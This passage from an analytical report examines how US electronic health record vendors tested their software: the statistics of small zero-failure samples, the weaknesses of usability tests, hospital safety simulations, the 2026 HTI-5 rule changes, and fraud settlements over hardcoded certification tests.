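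Some documents suggest that developers tailored their tests to their customers less than ONC had assumed. DrChrono's justification for its 2023 plan matches athenahealth's almost word for word, including the aim of using data from "as diverse a set of these settings as possible". In their reports for 2024, CGM and Flatiron Health, which sells software to cancer clinics, both described testing unused functions in a "semi-controlled setting", and the surrounding sentences are nearly identical. The companies may have shared a consultant or copied a published example. Shared wording doesn't make a test bad, and a common template could make results easier to compare, but these companies didn't use similar measures.

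### What a run without failures can prove

AllegianceMD reported 32 successes out of 32, and EHR Your Way reported 7 out of 7. Samples this small can produce perfect scores even when the true failure rate is surprisingly high.

Suppose a product fails in a proportion *p* of all exchanges, and that each trial is an independent random draw from those exchanges. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* trials all succeed is:

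(1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 trials, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so the bound is about 26 percent. A product that failed in a quarter of all exchanges would still have a slightly more than 1 in 20 chance of completing 10 trials without a failure.

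| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | athenahealth's sample documents sent to its sister product |
| 7 | 35% | EHR Your Way's app requests |
| 10 | 26% | |
| 30 | 9.5% | |
| 32 | 8.9% | AllegianceMD's sent summaries |
| 51 | 5.7% | AllegianceMD's received summaries |
| 299 | 1.0% | |

For larger samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. A developer would therefore need about 300 exchanges without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 percent. Small vendors whose customers rarely send summaries might need years to collect that many, so their weak results are not entirely their fault.

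These bounds are also too favourable to the developers in the table because none of the tests met the formula's assumptions. AllegianceMD and EHR Your Way removed invalid files or requests before calculating their rates. More importantly, the formula requires random trials, and a developer that chooses its own test sites is not sampling at random.

To see how much this matters, imagine a vendor with 100 clinics that all send the same number of summaries. Sixty use the standard set-up, where 1 percent of summaries fail. The other 40 have customised their systems, and there 30 percent fail. Across all the clinics, the failure rate is:

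0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%

If the vendor draws 30 summaries at random from all its clinics, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.874^30, or about 2 percent. If it draws all 30 from clinics with the standard set-up, the chance is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. In the second case it would probably report no failures, and a reader applying the formula would conclude that the failure rate was below 9.5 percent. The true rate is 12.6 percent overall and 30 percent at the customised clinics.

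A test can favor the software even if the vendor doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Customers who agree to help with a test are likely to be on good terms with the company and to run an up-to-date version of the software, and the software is most likely to work for those customers.

A separate problem is that the trials may not be independent. Thirty summaries sent from one clinic to one hospital on the same afternoon all depend on the same settings and security certificate, so they may all arrive or all fail depending on whether the certificate is still valid. For many kinds of fault, that sample provides little more evidence than a single trial.

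Large developers can mostly avoid these problems by analysing the logs of all their customers, as athenahealth did for its main measures. Oracle Health did the same for 2025, reporting that 99.8 percent of requests for a single patient's data succeeded across all its customers' live activity. Because the company did not choose among sites and the number of requests was enormous, sampling error is negligible, and the main uncertainty is what the company counted as a success. MEDITECH's 243 organisations are an intermediate case, because the number is large but the company did not explain how it arrived at them.

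### Faults that the testing found

There seems to be no public count of the non-conformities that developers found through real-world testing. Handley and colleagues wrote that the scheme had depended on developers finding and fixing such failures, but they gave no figures on whether this happened. ONC's public product list is little help because its entries don't have to include how a fault was found.

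The lack of reported failures could mean that the products worked well or that the tests were poor at finding faults, and the reports give some support to both explanations. Success rates above 99 percent on millions of live prescriptions are evidence that a common function works most of the time. For functions that developers tested only by counting successes, the absence of reported faults provides almost no information about whether the functions work well.

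Even so, the exercise may well have helped some developers in ways that barely show in the published documents. To report a failure rate, a company has to record failures, sort them by cause and decide which ones it can fix. When athenahealth did this for its immunisation messages, it found 5,924 errors across three message types that required changes to its own data mapping. They were a tiny fraction of the traffic, and the company attributed them to the demands of individual registries, so they may not have counted as non-conformities, but the company could still correct them. In its results for the previous year, athenahealth had said that the main lesson of the exercise was to keep its monitoring data up to date.

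In its 2023 results, Flatiron Health acknowledged that its 2022 count had wrongly included duplicates and messages not meant for registries, and it published a correction. This is the clearest example in these documents of repeated testing exposing an error. The incorrect figure had been public for about a year, apparently without anyone outside the company noticing.

Developers also learned which functions their customers rarely or never used. Oracle Health noted that fairly few apps had completed a bulk extract of patient data in 2025, and MEDITECH had to test some functions with invented patients because no customer was using those functions in live settings. A vendor can respond by training its users or redesigning the feature, and a regulator might reconsider whether the requirement is worth keeping.

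It is unclear how much of this learning resulted from the federal requirement. MEDITECH wrote that it had used existing performance monitoring tools, which would presumably have caught the same failures without a yearly report. It had originally planned to send test requests to its programming interfaces every quarter with Postman, a tool that lets a tester choose each request and inspect the reply. During the year it replaced this with counts of live activity, and reported 4,509,470 events for one interface criterion, 724,503 for another and 163,964 for a third, without a success rate for any of them. The change fitted ONC's preference for live data but made the testing less thorough in one respect, because MEDITECH lost the chance to compare each reply with the right answer.

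The scope also narrowed later. MEDITECH's *2025 Real World Testing Results* covers only the criteria for programming interfaces, following the government's recommendation. It no longer includes the share of patient summaries that failed, the one figure that had pointed to several hundred thousand unexplained failures two years earlier.

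## How rigorous were the usability safety tests that vendors designed?

Real-world testing did not cover usability. In US certification, the closest thing to a developer-designed safety test was the safety-enhanced design criterion. It required vendors to watch people use the functions where a confusing screen could hurt a patient, and to publish the results. Vendors ran these tests before certification, on their own set-up of the product and with invented patients, and usually not in the field.

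Usability problems can contribute to injuries, though nobody knows how often they do. In *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm*, Howe, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched 1.735 million safety reports from healthcare staff and found 557 that named a record system or its vendor, described possible harm and explicitly suggested that usability had played a part. Seven of these described events that could have caused permanent harm, and two described events that could have required life-saving treatment or led to a death. The 557 reports are only 0.03 percent of the total, but this is probably a large undercount, because someone reporting a wrong dose has little reason to name the software or describe the screen.

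### What the vendor had to test

A correction in the Federal Register lists the functions covered, including ordering medicines, laboratory tests and scans; checking for drug interactions and allergies; prescribing electronically; merging an incoming medicine list with the patient's existing one; and decision support.

The vendor first had to state its user-centred design process, meaning how it involved the eventual users while developing the product. It then wrote tasks for each function, recruited participants and watched them attempt the tasks on the finished design. For each task, it recorded the success and failure rates, the time taken and how easy participants found it. Its report also had to describe the participants, including their jobs and their experience with the product. Anyone could read the report through ONC's public product list.

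ONC specified more of the usability test than of the real-world test. It defined what to measure and, starting with the 2015 edition of its criteria, required at least ten participants for each function. But it set no limit on failures, so a vendor could meet the criterion even if all ten participants ordered the wrong dose, as long as it reported this accurately.

The vendor also chose the tasks. To test drug ordering, it could ask a participant to order a common antibiotic at the usual dose for a healthy adult. It could instead ask for a steroid whose dose falls every few days, for a patient whose other medicines complicate the choice. Both tasks test the same function, but the second is much more likely to expose a poorly designed screen.

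Ten participants are enough to find the worst problems. If a screen leads a proportion *p* of users into an error, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 5 participants | With 10 | With 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
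| 1% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

Testing will almost certainly reveal a flaw that affects three users in ten, but it will probably miss one that affects one user in a hundred, even with 15 participants. A hospital whose staff enter thousands of orders a week would encounter that rarer flaw constantly. The table also assumes that the test tasks involve the faulty screen. If none do, the test cannot find the flaw, however many people take part.

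### The 2015 review of vendors' reports

The reports were public, so outsiders could check how vendors had used this freedom. Researchers at the hospital group MedStar Health did this in *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (Ratwani, Benda and colleagues, 2015), a short paper in the medical journal JAMA. According to Healthcare Innovation, they started with the 50 vendors serving the most providers. Reports were available for 41 of them, all for products certified before the ten-person minimum existed.

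| Finding | Vendors (of 41) | Share | Did ONC require better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated no user-centred design process | 14 | 34% | Yes |
| Tested fewer than 15 people | 26 | 63% | No, 15 was a recommendation |
| Tested at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds | 9 | 22% | No |
| Used no physicians to test systems meant for physicians | 7 | 17% | No |
| Gave too little detail to tell whether physicians took part | 5 | 12% | Yes, reports had to describe participants |

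The news outlet McKnight's misreported the third row, writing that only 22 percent of vendors used participants with clinical backgrounds. In the paper, 22 percent is the share of vendors that used at least 15 such participants. Many of the others included some clinicians in their tests.

The first row is the most serious, because those vendors left out something ONC required. A missing statement doesn't prove that a company had no process. Ratwani made roughly this distinction in Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards*, saying that about a third of the vendors either had no such process or "certainly didn't attest to one". Still, checking whether a report names a design process takes a minute or two, and 14 of the 41 products were certified with reports that didn't name one. For these products, certification involved no judgement about the quality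 of the tests, and the check for completeness failed too.

The physician figures matter because a test with the wrong participants can miss the errors it is meant to find. A vendor's trainer or a medical secretary may complete a drug order without noticing that the default dose is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. The vendor needs to know whether a physician would notice the error or accept the default out of habit.

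The vendors described their weak tests openly enough for researchers to count the weaknesses, so this was not the kind of deception that led to the federal fraud cases. The paper measured how vendors tested their software, not how many errors clinicians made with it, so weak tests do not show that the products themselves were weak.

For *Electronic health record usability*, Ratwani, Fairbanks and colleagues (2015) visited 11 vendors to look beyond their paperwork. They sorted the vendors into three groups: those with well-developed user-centred design, those with a basic version and those that misunderstood the idea. Some in the last group thought it was enough to respond to customers' complaints and feature requests. Such a company could sincerely tell a regulator that it listened to its users even if it had never watched one try to place an order.

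### The choice of tasks

There is less evidence about the tasks than about the participants. *A framework for evaluating electronic health record vendor user-centered design and usability testing processes* (Ratwani, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a 15-point scale covering the design process, the test method and the reported results. The researchers tried it on two published vendor reports, which scored 15 and 5. Both vendors held certificates, so the criterion allowed that much variation. Two reports can't show what was typical, and the researchers used them only to demonstrate that the scale could distinguish a strong report from a weak one.

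In 2018 the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation, produced *Ways to Improve Electronic Health Record Safety* with MedStar and the AMA. Pew argued that test cases should reflect real clinical work, include known hazards, define success clearly, and give participants a goal instead of leading them through the steps. If the instructions tell a physician which menu to open and which box to tick, the test mostly measures whether the physician can follow them, and the success rate will be high on almost any screen.

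### The same tasks on four installed systems

The best evidence on how much the task matters comes from a study that vendors did not design. Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018), in *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, asked emergency physicians to carry out six tasks at four sites. Two sites used software from Epic and two used software from Cerner, then the two largest hospital vendors. At each site, 12 to 15 physicians worked on the system as their own organisation had set it up. The researchers recorded clicks, time and errors. For five of the tasks, the error rates at the best and worst sites were:

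| Task | Lowest error rate at any site | Highest error rate at any site |
|---|---|---|
| Order an X-ray | 16.7% | 25% |
| Order an MRI scan | 0% | 10% |
| Order a lactate blood test | 0% | 14.3% |
| Order Tylenol (paracetamol) | 0% | 30% |
| Order a tapering course of the steroid prednisone | 16.7% | 50% |

At the worst site, half the physicians made an error when ordering the steroid course. The participants were practising doctors doing fairly ordinary work on certified products.

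The X-ray and MRI tasks both test the ordering of images, but the highest error rate at any site for MRI orders (10 percent) was below the lowest for X-ray orders (16.7 percent). A vendor that tested imaging with an MRI order would therefore have reported a lower error rate than one that used an X-ray, without hiding anything, whichever of the four systems it tested.

The differences in error rates between sites are less certain because the groups were small. If 12 physicians attempted the steroid task at each of the best and worst sites, the rates correspond to two errors and six. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the two systems were equally error-prone, and comparing the best and worst of four sites makes it more likely. Chance is less likely to explain the differences in effort. For some tasks, physicians at one site needed about nine times as long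 and eight times as many clicks as physicians at another.

The researchers concluded that safety depended on both the vendor's design and local implementation. A vendor's usability test covers only the design, because it takes place before any hospital has set up the product.

### A test of the warnings in hospitals

A much larger body of evidence on installed systems comes from a simulation that US hospitals run through the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals on safety and was founded by large employers. Academic researchers developed the test. A hospital enters a set of fictional patients into its own record system, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A clinician then enters orders for those patients within a time limit and notes any warning or advice the system gives. Many of the orders resemble ones that have injured or killed real patients. The hospital submits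 these notes and receives a score based on the share of dangerous orders to which its system responded suitably.

The test is only partly independent. Neither the vendor nor the hospital writes the orders, which is the main advantage over a vendor's own test. But the hospital's staff run the simulation and record what they see, and the score feeds into a public rating. The test includes checks for implausible patterns of answers, a precaution that none of the vendor-designed tests had.

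Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analysed ten years of these results in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*, published in JAMA Network Open. They separated basic checks, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, from advanced ones, such as whether the dose suits the patient's kidney function.

| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
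|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |

In 2018, after nearly a decade of federal spending on certified software, the average hospital's system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders, and more than half of those that required advanced checks. The improvement is real but hard to interpret, because many more hospitals took part in later years and the early participants may have differed from the later ones. Hospitals that repeat the test also learn which kinds of orders it contains and can add warnings for them.

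The simulation measures how well one safeguard works after someone has made a mistake. A missed warning does not necessarily lead to an injury, because a pharmacist or nurse may catch the order. A good clinician also would not have entered many of these orders.

More recent results look similar. In *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023) combined the simulation scores of 112 hospitals with a survey of clinicians who used the systems. Scores averaged 67.3 percent and ranged from 29.7 to 97.3 percent. The average doesn't establish a trend, because this was a different and much smaller group of hospitals. The range matters more, because it means some hospitals' systems caught nearly everything in the simulation while others missed most of it. Hospitals whose clinicians rated their software more highly also tended to score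 better. That fits the idea that usability and safety are related, although a hospital with a capable IT department would probably do well on both whatever product it bought.

### Why the two kinds of test are hard to compare

The hospitals' 65.6 percent doesn't show that the high success rates in many vendors' usability reports were misleading, partly because the tests measure different things. A usability test measures whether a person can complete a task, while the simulation measures whether the software warns about a bad order. A product that made ordering very easy could do well in a usability test even if it never warned anyone.

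Local configuration is the bigger obstacle. When a hospital installs a record system, it decides which drug warnings appear, how severe an interaction must be to trigger one, and whether the warning interrupts the doctor or just appears at the side of the screen. It also creates its own order lists and default doses. The interaction data often comes from a third company's drug database.

Suppose a vendor's product, as delivered, would catch 45 of 50 dangerous orders. A hospital finds that its doctors dismiss most warnings without reading them, so it turns off the less serious categories. The installed system now catches 30:

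45 ÷ 50 = 90%, and 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

The vendor could correctly report 90 percent and the hospital 60 percent for the same version of the same software. The hospital's decision may have been sensible, since doctors who see fewer warnings may pay more attention to those that remain. Later versions of the Leapfrog test therefore include harmless orders to check whether a system also produces unnecessary warnings.

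Classen, Holmgren and colleagues found that hospitals using some vendors' products scored significantly higher than others, so the product matters. But scores also varied widely among hospitals with the same vendor. Differences between vendors also partly reflect their customers, because a company that sells mainly to large teaching hospitals has customers who can afford specialists to tune the warnings.

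Isolating the effect of configuration would require running the same orders on the product as the vendor delivers it and on the system as the hospital uses it, then comparing the scores. Safety-enhanced design required neither run. A good usability report therefore gives a hospital deciding what to buy some evidence about the design, but very little about how safe the system will be once the hospital has configured it.

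### The vendors' explanations

Vendors have blamed the difficulty of recruiting participants, the cost of testing and their customers' changes to the software.

Staff at the 11 companies that Ratwani's team visited described difficulty recruiting participants, observing clinical work in enough detail and, in some cases, getting support from their own managers. Physicians' time is expensive, and a company whose customers are a few dozen small practices has few physicians to ask. ONC's minimum of ten participants, below the 15 it had recommended, makes some allowance for this. But the 2015 review covered the vendors with the most users, which should have had the least trouble finding 15. Recruitment difficulties also can't explain why 14 of these vendors failed to state a design process, which takes only a few sentences.

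The cost argument is stronger for small vendors, because a usability test costs roughly the same whether the product has 50 customers or 5,000. It is also a better argument against large samples than against hard tasks. Asking ten physicians to order a tapering steroid course takes a few minutes longer than asking them to order a single tablet, and the multi-site study suggests that the harder task would reveal far more.

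The vendors' best defence is that hospitals customise the software, and the evidence from installed systems largely supports it. It isn't reasonable to blame a vendor for a warning that a hospital switched off. But the vendor does decide the default settings, how easily a hospital can disable an important check, and whether anyone sees the consequences. This defence also weakens the case for relying on the vendor's test, because if safety depends heavily on what happens after installation, a test that ends before installation can't provide much assurance, however well the vendor runs it.

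### What changed in October 2026

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop safety-enhanced design as part of a wider plan to cut certification requirements, and its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists it among the affected criteria. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the reasons were that vendors had widely adopted the practices, few people used the reports, and producing them had an administrative cost. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* notes that vendors could continue the practice voluntarily, and that contracts or market demand might encourage them to.

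That is plausible for the large vendors with established design teams. It is less convincing for the rest, because many vendors did less than ONC recommended, or even required, when the reports were mandatory and public. The claim that few people used the reports may well be true of hospitals choosing software, but researchers did use them, and much of what outsiders know about vendors' usability testing comes from that research.

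The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, kept the safety-enhanced design criterion. Pennic (2026) wrote in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that regulators had "held the line on usability". But what the criterion requires seems to have changed. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that draws on Pennic's outlet, reports that it moves from summative testing, which measures how users perform on the finished product, to attestation. A vendor would then declare that it had followed a suitable design process, without submitting test results. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed the rule in general terms and did not single out this change. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's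 audit office.

If Gayed's account is right, the new arrangement lowers vendors' costs but also reduces what others can learn. An attestation contains no tasks, participants or failure rates. Because vendors' reports were available, the 2015 review could identify 14 vendors that had stated no design process. Under the new arrangement, each of them could declare that it had one.

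## How was certification testing gamed?

A vendor that makes a false declaration to its certification body risks a federal fraud suit. The US Justice Department accused three large vendors of health records software of rigging their laboratory tests. It settled the suits with eClinicalWorks in 2017, Greenway Health in 2019 and NextGen Healthcare in 2023. No court ruled on the accusations. eClinicalWorks and NextGen denied them, while Greenway neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

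The suits relied on the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. Doctors claimed the money, not the vendors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against eClinicalWorks, doctors who used certified software could each receive up to $43,720 from Medicare over five years or $63,750 from Medicaid over six. If a vendor had obtained its certificate by deception, its customers' claims were false, even though the customers believed them to be true.

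The Act doesn't require proof of intent to defraud; "reckless disregard" of the truth is enough. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and two of the three cases began that way.

### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

In April 2013 eClinicalWorks declared to its certification body that its product met the 2014 edition of ONC's criteria. One criterion required electronic prescriptions to use RxNorm, a vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose, so that the clinic's and pharmacy's software refer to the same medicine. To meet this criterion, a product had to be able to look up any code in the full database.

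According to the complaint, the company read the published test script, found the 16 drugs that the tester would ask it to prescribe, and typed the codes for those drugs directly into its software, a practice called hardcoding. The tester followed the script, the software produced the 16 codes, and the certification body certified the product in July 2013.

The government alleged that the product sent prescriptions without RxNorm codes when used in doctors' offices. It identified drugs by business partners' private identifiers or by National Drug Codes, a different numbering system, and some of these codes were wrong. In 2014 and 2015 a business partner warned the company that some prescriptions contained a code for one drug and a description of another.

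The certification body tested the function again in May 2015, as part of its surveillance of certified products. It used the same script with the same 16 drugs, and the product passed again. Asking for just one other drug would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If the full vocabulary had 10,000 codes, for instance, the chance that a randomly chosen drug was one of the 16 would be:

16 ÷ 10,000 = 0.16%

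The complaint lists other faults. The audit log, which should track every change to a patient's record, was unreliable. Some orders for scans did not appear on screens that doctors might use to follow up on them. If a doctor customised a drug's strength, the software could stop checking that drug for interactions. The software also could not export all patients' records in one batch, and one employee wrote that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data".

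The missing interaction checks are a direct safety problem. RxNorm is an interoperability requirement, so a failure there affects patients only indirectly. In a March 2016 notice, the company warned customers that incorrect drug codes could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug, strength or form.

The government's complaint alleges financial loss and describes risks to patients, but does not name anyone injured by the software. KFF Health News, which investigated the case with Fortune, named Annette Monachelli as one of the patients it said the software's problems had put at risk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company left open any personal injury or criminal liability.

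### The whistleblower and the settlement

Brendan Delaney worked for New York City on installing eClinicalWorks' software at the Rikers Island jail complex. He filed his claim on 1 May 2015, according to the court papers, although KFF Health News dates it to 2011. According to VTDigger's *Health software maker settles fraud case* (2017), he alleged that the software did not reliably track medicines or laboratory results, and that the company had kept selling it without fixing the flaws customers reported. The government summarised his suit as concerning "bugs and problems". The 16 codes appear in the government's own complaint two years later, so investigators may have found the hardcoding only after Delaney gave them a reason to look.

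The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* states that the company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million of the $155 million settlement. The developer in charge of the RxNorm work paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to recommend its software.

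eClinicalWorks said that it had tested its software before release to make sure it met the requirements, and that it had settled to avoid the uncertainty of a long court case. But some of the facts come from the company itself. According to the complaint, it told the health department in December 2016, after learning of the investigation, that it had not included RxNorm codes in prescriptions before August 2016. That is a disclosure that the product lacked the function. It is not an admission that anyone rigged the test.

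For the next five years, the company was bound by the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2017). It had to hire an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls and report to the government every six months. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, list them on its customer portal, and offer free updates or a free transfer of data to a competitor. Senior managers, including the chief executive, had to certify every year that their departments complied.

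These terms applied to the product in use, which the laboratory script had never covered, and the government enforced them at least once. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with eClinicalWorks, LLC* records a penalty of $132,500 in July 2018 for failing to report patient safety issues on time. The penalty was small compared with the $155 million, but the government collected it without bringing another fraud suit.

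### Greenway's altered test version

Greenway's alleged method was almost the same. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the government claimed that Greenway wanted to be among the first companies with a product certified to the 2014 edition, and hardcoded its Prime Suite software to pass the public scripts for two vocabularies, RxNorm and SNOMED CT. SNOMED CT has standard codes for diagnoses and other clinical terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims* alleges that the company modified the version it tested to make the certifier believe the product could use the required terms.

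At a press conference covered by VTDigger, Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, put the false claims at $28 million. Greenway paid about twice that. Nolan described risks to patients from inaccurate prescriptions and missing medical histories, but said the complaint did not allege harm to any specific patient. Greenway's chief executive said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that all the company's products were still certified. Greenway also accepted five years of outside monitoring, on terms similar to those for eClinicalWorks.

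### NextGen's temporary add-on

NextGen had a companion product called the Knowledge Based Model, a collection of templates that its programmers could change much faster than the main software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) alleges that the company built some of the functions it needed to pass into a temporary version of these templates, used only during certification testing. NextGen did not mention the templates when the certification body asked, in a questionnaire, about additional software used in the test.

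The complaint quotes employees who called the approach "smoke & mirrors" and a manager who later wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." NextGen's leaders argued internally that they could use a temporary add-on because they were submitting only the main product for certification. This argument is poor because the main product allegedly could not pass without the add-on, and ONC's rules required developers to disclose outside components they relied on.

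According to the complaint, NextGen had a real product but took this risk to save time. Managers wrote that they could not "lag behind" competitors and that waiting for a finished version would delay certification by more than two months. Greenway allegedly took its shortcut for the same reason.

NextGen released the software in the autumn of 2013, about half a year after certification. On its own, the main product allegedly could not record vital signs, create the required patient summaries or code patients' problems in SNOMED CT. Customers who also installed the released version of the templates had some of these functions, but with serious errors. The templates sometimes assigned the wrong code to a diagnosis, and they miscalculated body mass index.

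Three later versions then received certificates without new tests by inheriting certified status. NextGen told its certification body that it had made no changes that harmed the certified functions. That assurance, even if true, did not help customers if the functions had been missing from the start.

NextGen paid $31 million. Commins (2023) reported in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations* that the company denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid long and expensive litigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* does not mention a monitoring agreement like those in the two earlier cases.

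### Related cases up to 2026

Prosecutors in Vermont, who worked on all three cases, said in 2023 that they had resolved five investigations into health record companies. One of the others involved Modernizing Medicine, which sells software to dermatologists and other specialists. Amanda Long, a former vice president of the company, sued it in 2017. According to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, she alleged that it had cheated on certification tests.

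The government did not repeat that allegation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2022) against the company mainly concerns illegal payments for recommendations and referrals. Its only allegation about the software is that the product "did not always" let users record information in the required vocabularies. Prosecutors may have found the evidence of cheating too weak, or they may have had a stronger case on the payments. Either way, this case is weaker evidence of rigged testing than the other three.

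eClinicalWorks also faced a second whistleblower suit after its settlement. U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Permenter et al v. eClinical Works LLC* (2022) shows that the case was still before the court in December 2022. NextGen's settlement seems to be the latest with a records vendor over certification testing, although others may be under way, because whistleblower suits begin under seal.

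### Who found the problems

Whistleblowers who worked with the software started two of the three cases. Delaney was installing eClinicalWorks' software in a jail. Toby Markowitz and Elizabeth Ringold, nurses who used NextGen's product in South Carolina's prison system, sued NextGen in November 2018 and received $5.58 million. Greenway's case had no whistleblower, and the Justice Department pursued the company directly, as McDermott Will & Emery noted. The department had by then spent years on the eClinicalWorks case, which involved the same kind of hardcoding, so it probably knew what to look for.

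In all three cases the government described the certification body as a victim of deception. That is partly fair. ONC approved the scripts, and according to the NextGen complaint, both the laboratory and the certification body relied on what the developer told them about its product. The certification bodies also caught some faults. In spring 2015 eClinicalWorks' certification body concluded that the product did not meet the data export requirement, around the time it passed the product on drug codes for the second time. Anyone who tries to export data will notice that the function is missing, but a tester won't notice hardcoded drug codes without trying a drug other than the sixteen in the software.

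The certification bodies were checking whether a product could perform the listed steps, and the products could. A regulator that relies on these bodies to find fraud therefore has to let them depart from those steps.

Relying on whistleblowers to expose gamed tests is slow. eClinicalWorks settled almost four years after certification, and NextGen more than ten years after. By November 2016, 39,480 healthcare providers had told the government that they met the payment scheme's requirements using eClinicalWorks' software. Evidence was also lost, because NextGen did not keep the temporary templates, and the government could not establish exactly what those templates had done during the test.

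Whistleblowers still use the False Claims Act heavily. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that they had filed more than 780 suits across all industries in the fiscal year by April. Delaney received about 19 percent of the main settlement payment, and the two nurses received 18 percent of NextGen's. But the Act offers this reward only where federal money is at stake, so an employee who exposes a misleading test of a product that the government doesn't pay for would receive nothing under it.

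### Miscounts of real use

Two of the complaints also involve figures from live use, so they are the closest of these allegations to a manipulated field test. To qualify for federal payments, doctors had to give patients summaries after a certain share of office visits, and the vendors' software calculated that share.

An early version of Greenway's product allegedly got this percentage wrong. The government claimed that Greenway discovered the error partway through a year and left it in place because a correct figure would have cost some customers their payments.

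At eClinicalWorks, the software allegedly counted patients where it should have counted visits. Suppose 100 patients make 300 visits, and the doctor gives each patient one summary:

100 ÷ 300 = 33%, but 100 ÷ 100 = 100%

An outside auditor noticed the problem in July 2012 while checking one customer's figures. An eClinicalWorks employee then wrote in an internal email that the company had known about it "for a long time". To find the error, the auditor needed only the customer's figures and a definition of the measure that the vendor had not written.

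That fixed definition also made the figure false. Under the later real-world testing rule, a developer could have openly chosen "patients who received at least one summary" as its measure and truthfully reported 100 percent, though the number would have been just as uninformative.

### Why these cases are not evidence about field plans

The three rigged tests were scripted, and the vendors knew every step in advance. The alleged conduct ended by 2017, more than four years before developers had to file their first real-world test plans. None of the government's allegations against these companies concerns fraud in such a plan, and the cases can't show whether developers have been honest in their plans since then.

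The lack of such allegations is not very reassuring either. Developers published their first results reports in 2023, and a case over one of them might not become public until 2033 if it took as long as NextGen's. There may also be little fraud to find, because a developer that writes its own test can usually choose one that its product will pass without cheating.

A field test could have caught the hardcoding, since doctors prescribe far more than 16 drugs, but only with the right measure. eClinicalWorks' prescriptions did reach pharmacies, with other codes instead of RxNorm codes. A count of prescriptions sent, the measure the company published for 2023, would therefore have looked excellent in 2014 too. A tester who checked a few live prescriptions for the RxNorm code would have found the fault.

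### Four routes to an uninformative pass

There are at least four ways a product can pass a test without the result revealing much about it. None of these cases tested the claims about field plans below, so those claims are inferences from ONC's rule and the False Claims Act.

| Route | In a scripted test | In a developer-written field plan | What publishing the plan beforehand does |
|---|---|---|---|
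| Building to a known test | Illegal if the developer falsely claims the product meets the whole criterion | Rarely necessary; illegal on the same terms | Nothing, as the developer already knows the test |
| Choosing an easy test | Not available, as the regulator writes the script | Mostly lawful | Exposes the weakness but doesn't prevent it |
| Choosing favourable sites or periods | Hardly applies in a laboratory | Lawful within each type of care setting | Prevents later switching, if the plan names sites and dates |
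| Selective reporting | Difficult, as the laboratory records the result | Partly lawful | Prevents most of it for planned measures, if someone compares the documents |

Preparing for a published script is legal, and every sensible vendor does it. But the government objected to the declaration that the product could do everything the criterion required, when the company allegedly knew it could not. The best-known example of building to a known test is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

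A developer can choose an easy test without telling such a lie. It could count successful messages, describe the method accurately and file a complete plan. It would still break the rules if it designed the test to avoid reporting a fault it already knew about.

Vendors also know which customers are satisfied and could use that information to choose test sites. Modernizing Medicine allegedly gave dissatisfied customers a "red status" in its database and steered potential buyers away from them, and a sales representative asked for the "largest, happiest, most satisfied practice" to show one of these buyers. NextGen allegedly required its paid reference customers to be "a positive showcase". These allegations concern sales visits, and the alleged offence was paying for the recommendations. Choosing satisfied customers as references is normal business practice, as McDermott Will & Emery pointed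 out.

Publishing the plan first is more useful for stopping vendors from choosing a favourable test period. Suppose a fault blocks a vendor's messages from March to June. If the vendor can choose its test period afterwards, it will pick July through September. If it had committed the previous December to testing from April to June, the results would show the fault. A plan that specifies only "three months at two clinics" still lets the vendor choose the months and the clinics later.

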